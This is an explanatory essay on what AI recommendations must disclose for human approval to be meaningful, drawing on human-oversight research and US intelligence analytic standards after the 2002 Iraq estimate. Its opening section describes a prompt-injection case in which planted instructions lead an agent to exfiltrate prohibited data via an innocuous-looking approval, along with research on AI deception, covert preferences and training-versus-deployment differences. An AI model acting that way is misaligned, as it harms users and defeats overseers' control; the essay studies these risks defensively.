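# What an AI recommendation must disclose for human approval to mean anything

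## What is a human approver supposed to catch?

An AI recommendation is a decision or action that an AI system proposes and that takes effect only if a person agrees. The approver is the person with authority to accept, change or refuse it. Hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare agencies use AI tools this way, and so do people who let an AI agent handle their email and files. The common name for this arrangement is "human in the loop". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines it as an arrangement in which people keep the authority to decide, and review and approve actions before a system carries them out.

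Approval protects someone only if the approver can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. That depends partly on disclosure, meaning anything the approver can see about how the system reached the recommendation or what it will do. US intelligence agencies addressed an older version of this problem with rules for what analysts must show their readers, such as sources, confidence, assumptions and alternatives. Whether similar rules suit AI recommendations depends first on what the approver is supposed to catch.

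*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary case of a head scan as an illustration. An AI tool analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the flagged regions, reads the images and decides whether to intervene. If the doctor agrees with the tool when it is wrong, a missed bleed is treated late, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary procedure.

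The second case involves an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as email and file access to work through a task in several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. During the task, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but approving the request would send the auditor the raw rows, which the user prohibited.

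The doctor in the first case can reread the scan from scratch, but the user in the second has only a file name. Without further disclosure, the user could not find the problem at the approval prompt, however carefully they looked.

### Four kinds of hidden consideration

A hidden consideration is something that influenced the recommendation and that the approver does not see. There are four kinds:

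1. an error of fact or inference;
2. an unstated assumption or value weighting;
3. a preference that the developer, the operator (the organisation that deploys the system) or an instruction put there;
4. an aim that the system itself conceals.

Errors are the most familiar thing an approver is supposed to catch. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the first known arrest in the United States due to faulty facial recognition, in which Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. In London, officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In both cities, each match was either right or wrong, and an approver with independent evidence could have caught the error without knowing how the software worked.

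A recommendation can also mislead without containing an error, because it holds only under an unstated assumption. Suppose a purchasing assistant recommends the supplier with the lowest unit price, which is sound advice only if the buyer can store a year's stock. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, call this conditional warrant, meaning that the recommendation has support in the situation as described, but not under every reasonable way of making that situation more specific. They test for it by asking the model the same question several times, then reordering or rewording the options, then narrowing the situation, and finally broadening or shifting it. If the recommendation stays the same under repetition and rewording but changes when the situation narrows, it depends on something the original question left open. A model may express high confidence in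 a recommendation and still reverse it when a plausible detail is added, so its stated confidence is a poor guide here.

Value weightings are harder to identify because they can enter the decision through the approver. Courts in the United States use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Those who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, without realising it.

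Planted preferences differ from assumptions because somebody put them there, whether the developer in training, the operator in its standing instructions, or an outsider, as with the vendor's note in the invoice case. An operator that earns commission from one supplier could instruct its purchasing assistant to favour that supplier whenever several are acceptable. The assistant would then have a lean, a preference for one of several defensible options, and the approver would have no false statement to find. Researchers have tested whether analysts notice when an agent secretly leans. Evidence of the preference may well exist in an instruction file or a log, but the approver would have to get it from a source other than the system's own explanation.

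Concealed aims are the worst case for disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. It cites experiments in which models learned to produce false information to complete tasks and kept doing so despite safety measures, and others in which models behaved differently in training and in deployment. These findings bear on approval only indirectly, but they suggest that a system with a concealed aim could shape its own disclosure to serve that aim. This is a reason to take the facts from another source. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate recorder logs what the agent did and never relies on the agent's account.

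An approver does not always have to work out which kind is present. In the invoice case, a user who learned that the attachment contains raw rows could refuse on that ground without ever hearing of the vendor's note. An approver can reject a forbidden consequence without finding its cause, at least when the consequence is visible before the action happens. This does not help much with a lean, where each option looks acceptable on its own.

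### What makes an approval meaningful

Many policies call for human review, but few say what it must achieve. Green reviewed 41 documents on government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so even nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion. Only seven call for the human's part to be "meaningful", and none defines the word precisely. Together, these seven suggest that the person must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm operates, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

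Green doubts that authority to disagree, explanations, or training does much good. Judges already have the authority to disagree, and in several US jurisdictions they have used it to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. In the studies Green cites, explanations did not improve people's use of predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Training and explicit instructions to verify did not remove the tendency to defer. The evidence dates from 2022 or earlier and much of it concerns tools that produce a score or a match, so it does not settle how people handle a recommendation that comes with sources and reasons.

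A more exact account comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions and hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all of them:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
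- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a person who signs without the power, the knowledge or the self-control to do otherwise is not morally responsible for the outcome.

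Disclosure serves epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues link explanations, logs and what-if analyses to that condition alone. Causal power has to come from options to intervene, and fitting intentions depend on matters such as motivation and the absence of conflicting roles. Their example of conflicting roles is a human resources manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it, and a fuller explanation of the ranking does not remove that reason. More information could even make abuse easier for a reviewer with bad intentions.

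Giving approvers information also doesn't guarantee that they learn what matters. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had the sample solutions, the students' answers and the points the AI had given, which was everything they needed to check any one grade. But they had only 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often checked every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

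### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny of its output. Researchers first described it in aviation. Green explains that it produces two kinds of error: omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Overreliance here means the outcome, accepting a wrong recommendation. It often accompanies automation bias but can occur without it. The user who approves sending report.csv has overrelied on the agent, but not through a lack of scrutiny, because the bare prompt contained nothing to scrutinise.

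*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers made up the suggestions, the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how any real product performs.

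Knowing about AI's failings does not seem to protect people fully. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

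People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that this was significantly more common than following incorrect advice, both at the United States Military Academy at West Point and among the general public. Measures that only make approvers more suspicious could therefore lead such people to make worse decisions.

### Why one rate is not enough

An approver who refuses everything catches every bad recommendation but also blocks every sound one, so Hossain and colleagues report two measures. The unsafe approval rate, which should be low, is the share of recommendations that people approve when they should refuse them. The legitimate approval rate, which should be high, is the share of sound recommendations that people approve.

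Overall accuracy is no substitute, because it depends on how common bad recommendations are. The table compares two imaginary approvers with the study participants who saw a conventional approval prompt. Half the requests in the study were bad. The last column applies the same rates to a workplace where one request in a hundred is bad.

| Approver | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Accuracy, half bad | Accuracy, 1 in 100 bad |
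|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1% |
| Participants with a conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | about 91% |

Where bad requests are rare, approving everything without reading it beats the real participants on accuracy, though it stops nothing.

Signal detection theory uses the two rates to separate sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes bad work from good, from the criterion, which is how readily they reject. Let *H* be the share of bad recommendations refused and *F* the share of sound ones refused. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the participants with a conventional prompt, *H* is 0.45 and *F* is 0.083, so *d′* is about 1.26 and *c* is about 0.75. They had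 some ability to tell the requests apart, and the positive *c* means they were biased towards approving.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting only the errors an overseer catches can hide how often it rejects correct recommendations. Five AI models acted as overseers and judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They caught at least 99% of the errors, with or without an account of how an assistant had checked its work. But as these accounts became longer and more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The study doesn't show whether people respond to long accounts in the same way.

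### Do oversight rules protect faulty systems?

Green's larger objection is that when a rule requires human oversight and the oversight does not work, an agency may adopt a flawed system because it relies on a safeguard that catches little. The system then gets less scrutiny than it would have had with no safeguard. Blame also shifts to lower-ranking staff. After the Detroit arrest, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, although they had not chosen the system.

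Green sees a similar flaw in the reasoning of *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is pointless, and if it does change sentences, its quality matters and the judge's discretion does not excuse a poor score. This argument seems right, and it applies well beyond courts.

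In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) restate the charge for current AI and ask what evidence shows that the human has an effect in any given system. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. But outperforming the better of the two is a demanding standard. An approver whose job is to stop a few severe mistakes could be worth having even if they lower average accuracy, provided those mistakes would do more harm than the approver does by holding up good recommendations.

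Green proposes testing human oversight before relying on it. An agency would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the particular tool, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It would also have to publish its case for public approval before adopting the tool, and monitoring would continue afterwards. There is reason to think some systems would pass. Sterz and colleagues point to operators who identified automated errors, and child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's mistakes. Testing would not answer every objection, since Green also holds that some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be unjust even with accurate software and excellent reviewers.

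According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Checking tasks are well suited to studying whether people catch errors, because an experimenter can plant a wrong total and count who finds it. But an approver who finds every wrong total may still miss a bias towards one supplier among several acceptable ones, which such a test would not measure.

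## What must intelligence analysts disclose to the people they advise?

A president or cabinet secretary reading an intelligence assessment is in much the same position as the user who saw only the file name report.csv. They must act on a judgment about, say, a foreign weapons programme, but usually cannot question the informant, read the intercepted messages or redo the analysis. To decide how far to rely on the judgment, they need the analysts to disclose what it is based on.

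Analysts also have a reason to sound sure, because they want to be believed. Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early methods of analysis, said that intelligence officers would wish to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good (quoted in Marchio, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, 2026). But readers may believe analysts who know very little.

According to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*, US intelligence agencies do not make policy recommendations. Their analysts judge what is happening or likely to happen, and policymakers choose what to do about it. This makes the parallel with AI recommendations inexact.

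### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of assessment that US agencies produce. It concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

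The presidential WMD Commission reported on the failure in March 2005. In its covering letter, the commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed a lack of good information and serious errors of analysis, but also the agencies' failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

The judgment on biological weapons shows how weak sourcing can go unnoticed. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, analysts had earlier judged that Iraq could have such weapons, but in the 2002 estimate they expressed "high confidence" that it had them. They changed their judgment largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who made up a story about mobile factories for making biological agents. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give American officers direct access. Between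 January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him. Three other informants seemed to corroborate him, with one report each. In May 2002 the Defense Department service issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator, but it failed to recall his report, and analysts kept using it.

Analysts initially included caveats about the claim that Iraq had mobile units for producing biological agents. In December 2000, they attributed the claim to "a single source" and wrote that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, still relying on that source, known as Curveball, they judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002, the director of the CIA told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed the mobile units.

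The nuclear judgment, which the agencies made with "moderate confidence", had a different weakness. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and were made of the same material. But analysts had started from the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, as it had before the 1991 Gulf War. The commission thought this was a reasonable hypothesis that had hardened into a presumption. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story", so even contrary evidence seemed to support their view.

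The WMD Commission's *Overview of the Report* argues that the estimate would have been "far more defensible" if it had relied openly on Iraq's past conduct. It would still have been wrong, but a policymaker can weigh an argument from past conduct without access to secrets. The secret reports made the argument look confirmed. The Senate's intelligence committee had reached a similar verdict in July 2004, finding that the main judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

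The estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, placed at the end of the key judgments, and an admission that analysts lacked specific information on many key aspects of the Iraqi programmes. But a general admission of ignorance does not show readers which conclusions depend on the missing information. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was also blunter. The classified text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public version opens with "Iraq has continued", which makes the judgment read as a fact.

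None of this shows that better disclosure would have prevented the war. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so its findings concern only what the agencies told them.

### From the 2004 law to Directive 203

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, while the commission was still at work. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies. It also required the director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and produced with sound analytic methods, or "tradecraft". ODNI explained these requirements in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it first issued in June 2007 and replaced in January 2015.

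Marchio, who led a 2014 rewrite of the directive, studied the origins of its standards and found that many of the reforms after 2004 had precedents in the 1970s, when the agencies experimented with ways to evaluate their own reports. Many of those initiatives disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Iraq failure.

The nine tradecraft standards have the same wording in the 2015 original and in the amended text the director approved in June 2023. ODNI describes the amendments as technical. They gave more independence to the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, and required annual training. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 203 under a notice that the agencies' policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction". The Federation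 of American Scientists' dated list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, has no newer version.

The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to have the general qualities that Congress named and sets out nine tradecraft standards. Four of them deal most directly with what a reader needs to judge an assessment: the quality of its sources, its uncertainty, its assumptions and the alternatives to its conclusion.

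### Sources

Analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and describe the quality of each. A companion rule, ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite sources in numbered endnotes. Each note identifies who produced the information and gives a title, a date and a reference that lets a reader with the right clearance find it. Analysts must add a note wherever a judgment, an alternative view or a level of confidence depends on a source.

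An endnote helps the reader find a source but not decide whether to believe it. For that, the directive adds two kinds of description:

- A source descriptor is a short account of what makes one source more or less credible. It can cover whether the source was in a position to know, how old the information is, what motives or biases the source may have, and whether someone may be feeding it false information.
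- A source summary statement assesses the sources together. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and where they corroborate or contradict one another.

Curveball's reports show why the difference matters. An analyst could have cited dozens of them, each in a correct endnote, and the page would have looked well supported. The analyst could have used a descriptor to warn that the information came through a foreign service and that American officers had no direct access to the informant, and a summary statement to add that nearly all the reporting on mobile factories came from him. The WMD Commission noticed the same problem in the President's Daily Brief, the president's short morning intelligence report. Frequent items on one topic gave an impression of mounting evidence, even when they all came from the same source, and a longer list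 of footnotes would have strengthened that impression.

Under Directive 206, analysts should also avoid exhaustive lists of sources, and they may not add background references merely to show how widely they searched.

Analysts must take the descriptor for an intelligence source from the original reporting, so if the collecting officers never vetted the informant, the analyst may have no warning to pass on. ODNI also "strongly" encourages summary statements but does not require them. In a crisis, analysts may issue a report without full sourcing and supply it up to 30 days later, by which time the policymaker may have acted. Agencies remove sourcing information from versions meant for the public.

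The newest addition is a standard ODNI issued in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information. ExecutiveGov reports that this includes services that use AI.

### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 separates two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is how probable an event or development is. Confidence is how well founded the analyst's judgment is, given the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

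For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, each with the same seven steps:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

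The scale excludes 0% and 100%, so it has no term for certainty. Its terms also cover ranges of different widths: "roughly even chance" spans ten percentage points, while "likely" spans 25, from 55% to 80%. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use one set of terms, because a reader who sees "likely" on one page and "probable" on the next may look for a difference that isn't there. Analysts who mix terms must include a note explaining that the terms mean the same thing.

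Suppose two analysts each judge it likely that a country will test a missile this month. One has fresh satellite images of a rocket being fuelled and intercepted orders to the launch crew. The other has a year-old account from a single defector. Both give the same likelihood, but the first can have high confidence in the judgment and the second should have low confidence. The difference matters to a policymaker deciding whether to act now or wait. One new report would probably change the first judgment much less than the second, which it could easily overturn, so waiting for more information may be worthwhile in the second case.

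Suppose an analyst writes, "We have high confidence that a test is likely." A hurried reader may remember only "high confidence" and conclude that a test is almost certain, although "likely" can mean as little as 55%. "We have low confidence that a test is likely" is even more misleading, because a reader could easily take it as a prediction that no test will happen. To avoid this confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The analyst could instead write, "A test this month is likely. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one source whose information is a year old."

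The explanation in that last sentence is as important as the label. The directive has a scale for likelihood but none for confidence, so two analysts could mean different things by "moderate". The 2002 estimate gave its readers confidence levels without the reasons for them. A reader who learned that "high confidence" in Iraq's biological weapons rested mainly on one unvetted informant would have had grounds to object. Under the directive, analysts should now explain the basis for their uncertainty, including gaps in knowledge and how far a judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also identify developments that would make them more or less certain.

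### Key assumptions

Analysts should clearly separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. In the case of the aluminium tubes, the information was their size and material, the assumption was that Iraq was hiding a nuclear programme, and the judgment was that the tubes were for centrifuges. If an analyst doesn't separate these, the reader may think an intelligence source reported the whole passage.

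Under the directive, analysts should explicitly state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, but they do not have to list every assumption they make. They should also explain what happens to the judgment if a stated assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, identify indicators, which are observable signs that would change the judgment.

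An analyst following this rule in 2002 might have written, "We assume that Iraq has kept a secret nuclear programme. If it has not, these tubes are probably for rockets, and we lose our main evidence that the programme has restarted. A close match with Iraq's known rockets would suggest that the tubes are rocket parts." A policymaker reading this would have known which assumption to question and could have asked whether anyone had compared the tubes with the rockets.

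The indicator also makes it harder for analysts to explain away evidence against an assumption when it arrives, because they have written down in advance what would count against it. This addresses the commission's complaint that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

Analysts can disclose an assumption only if they notice it. Those who worked on Iraq had come to treat theirs as settled, and people rarely think to list what they no longer doubt. The rule probably works better for assumptions that analysts make knowingly than for the shared beliefs that caused most of the errors in 2002.

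### Alternatives

The directive calls on analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, because a rival explanation can reveal an assumption that nobody thought to question. This matters most when uncertainty is large, when the subject is complex (as in forecasting) or when an unlikely event would have severe consequences. For each alternative, analysts should discuss points such as its assumptions, its likelihood or what it would mean for US interests. They should also identify indicators that would make it more or less likely.

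Assessing an alternative takes more than mentioning it. The agencies knew Iraq had said the aluminium tubes were for rockets. According to the WMD Commission, analysts went wrong by concentrating on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges. They could, but they were better suited to rockets. Analysts should have compared how well each explanation accounted for the tubes' dimensions and material. They would then have had to show the reader the evidence for rockets.

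Analysts should also tell policymakers about significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies. This gives policymakers an alternative from people who believe it, which may be more searching than one that analysts construct as an exercise.

### The other five standards

The remaining standards concern how useful, clear and accurate a report is, though some of them also require disclosure.

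- **Relevance:** analysts should address what their findings imply for the reader, including threats and opportunities for action.
- **Argument:** the main message comes first, and the report should acknowledge significant information both for and against its judgments.
- **Change:** analysts should state whether a major judgment is new, consistent with earlier reports or different from them, and should make clear what new information or reasoning led to it.
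- **Accuracy:** analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can and should not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong.
- **Visuals:** reports should use charts, maps or other images where these convey something better than text, and the same standards apply to them.

The rule on change could have helped with Iraq. A policymaker who read in 2002 that Iraq "has" biological weapons needed to know that earlier estimates had said only that it could have them, and that the change was based mainly on one informant. Analysts had disclosed part of this in a 2000 update, where they attributed a more serious assessment to "new intelligence", but that phrase did not show how thin the evidence was.

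The rule on accuracy is meant to prevent a different abuse of caveats, which is hedging until no outcome could prove the report wrong. Such a report could satisfy every rule about uncertainty but would be useless to someone who has to decide. The accuracy rule also requires analysts to convey the message they intend, so a technically correct sentence that readers predictably misunderstand does not meet it.

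### How binding are the standards?

All analytic reports must be consistent with the standards, but the directive leaves analysts a good deal of discretion. Within the nine tradecraft standards, ODNI uses "must" only for the wording of likelihood and confidence. The rules on describing sources, stating key assumptions and assessing alternatives use "should", and agencies apply all nine standards to suit each report's purpose, deadline and readers. Some flexibility makes sense, since a warning of an attack tonight cannot include as much supporting detail as a yearly forecast. But it means the firmest requirements are the ones that are easiest to check, and analysts must use their own judgment in applying those that would have mattered most in 2002.

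Each agency must review its own reports against the standards. ODNI also evaluates hundreds of reports from across agencies, interviews senior readers and reports to Congress every year. Analysts who think a report is biased can complain to an official in their own agency and then to the ODNI ombuds. So policymakers who cannot inspect the evidence have some assurance that other people are examining how analysts present it.

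However, formal review can reward the wrong things. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". It says the rules for formatting endnotes are extremely detailed, but there is little guidance on images and digital displays, which can make a conclusion look more certain than the evidence allows. A reviewer can confirm that a report has a source summary and a paragraph on alternatives, but this does not show that its judgments are more accurate or that its readers make better decisions.

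## Do the intelligence standards make analysis and decisions better?

Analysts may comply with the standards in Directive 203 without becoming more accurate, and a more accurate report may not change the reader's decision. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) knew of no earlier experiment on the standards, although agencies had used them for eleven years. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that each tested only one part of the standards.

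### Do raters agree on which reports comply?

ODNI's evaluators rate a report on each standard, usually as poor, fair, good or excellent. Two people using this scale should give the same report similar ratings. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 15 humanities postgraduates who had marked essays before. After two hours of training, each scored the same 64 reports on eight of the nine standards. The reports dealt with invented intelligence problems that came with all the information needed to solve them.

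The researchers measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and one between 0.60 and 0.74 is good. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.366. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.608, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.897. According to van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, ODNI's method requires two raters to agree on a score and a third to check it. However, real reports are harder to judge than these exercises.

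Training may help, but the evidence is weak. In the 2018 experiments, 41 students who had only read the rating scale reached a reliability of 0.294 with three raters per report. Another 36, who first practised in small groups, reached 0.612. The 0.612 figure comes from ten reports, and its margin of error includes zero. The researchers had also picked reports on which the untrained students disagreed most, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

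Raters can agree on a score and still reward the wrong thing. One participant in the 2019 study said the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another complained that a report could earn "fair" for stating a probability without explaining it, but lose marks for explaining it badly. An analyst who knew this would have a reason to disclose less. Van Gelder adds that a tired rater may check that a report separates its assumptions from its information without working out what the assumptions are. If an evaluator just adds up the scores, a report with terrible logic can still do well.

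The accuracy standard has a similar problem. Its three levels, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", seem to describe how definitely the analyst commits to a judgment, so a definite judgment that turns out to be false could apparently get the top mark.

### What does "moderate confidence" mean?

Because the directive has no scale for confidence, agencies have set their own criteria. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, compared these criteria using information up to April 2019. ODNI released the study in 2024. Most agencies used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about how to choose between them. All of them gave most weight to source quality. Some also considered the analysts' assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception.

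Suppose analysts have an excellent source but must assume that a foreign leader's plans have not changed since the source last reported. An agency that looks mainly at sources could report high confidence, while one that also considers assumptions could report moderate confidence from the same evidence. A policymaker who compared the two reports would think the agencies disagreed, when they had only measured confidence differently.

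The study found that senior readers were confused about what the confidence levels meant, even after the 2015 rule put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports, which makes the label nearly useless. The researchers set out four options without choosing one: improve the guidance, make the concept more rigorous, replace it, or do nothing.

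They also doubted that likelihood and confidence are fully separable, and called it nonsensical to say with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. But *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes a similar real case. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. By Hayden's account, analysts were virtually certain that the site had a military purpose, but they could not find the other facilities that a weapons programme would need. Hayden therefore reported low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike, partly for that reason. Near-certainty and low confidence can sensibly go together when analysts feel sure of something they could not prove to a sceptic.

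Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single label with three statements: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how far new information could change the judgment. They tested these on 223 officials at the National War College, who read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike and restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave a probability and one sentence covering the three points, with the wording varied at random. All three statements affected how officials judged the proposals.

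When analysts said that more investigation could change their assessment, officials' support for waiting averaged more than 5 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed with one another. When they said it was unlikely to, support averaged 5.01 if the analysts disagreed and 4.31 if they largely agreed. So officials can make sensible use of the reasons behind a confidence level, even without special instructions. This supports the directive's requirement that analysts explain their uncertainty, though the experiment did not compare these explanations with a label such as "moderate" on its own.

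### Do readers understand words such as "unlikely"?

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion's chances of success as "fair". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that a general who had worked on the assessment still regretted in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures, because he believed others had misread the word.

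The directive's likelihood scale is supposed to prevent such misreadings, but a reader who doesn't know the scale will give the words their ordinary meaning. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, cite typical readings from Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 review of earlier studies. The table compares these readings with the directive's ranges.

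| Term | Directive 203 | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 86% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 85% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 8% |

Four of the six readings fall inside the official range, but "almost certain" and "unlikely" do not. The mismatch for "unlikely" is more dangerous. If an analyst thinks an attack has a 40% chance of happening and writes "unlikely", as the standard requires, a typical reader will imagine less than half that risk, even if the analyst's estimate is accurate.

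One remedy is to base the scale on how people ordinarily understand probability terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) constructed scales from evidence of this kind and found that people understood them better than the scales then used by the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. Another remedy is to state the probability as a number.

### Do numbers change what officials decide?

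Many intelligence professionals have resisted numerical estimates because they fear that a precise figure makes a guess look scientific and encourages rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear on 407 national security officials taking advanced military courses, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel. Of the 407 officials, 208 considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents, while the other 199 considered only the rescue. The researchers also gave all three scenarios to 1,458 people online.

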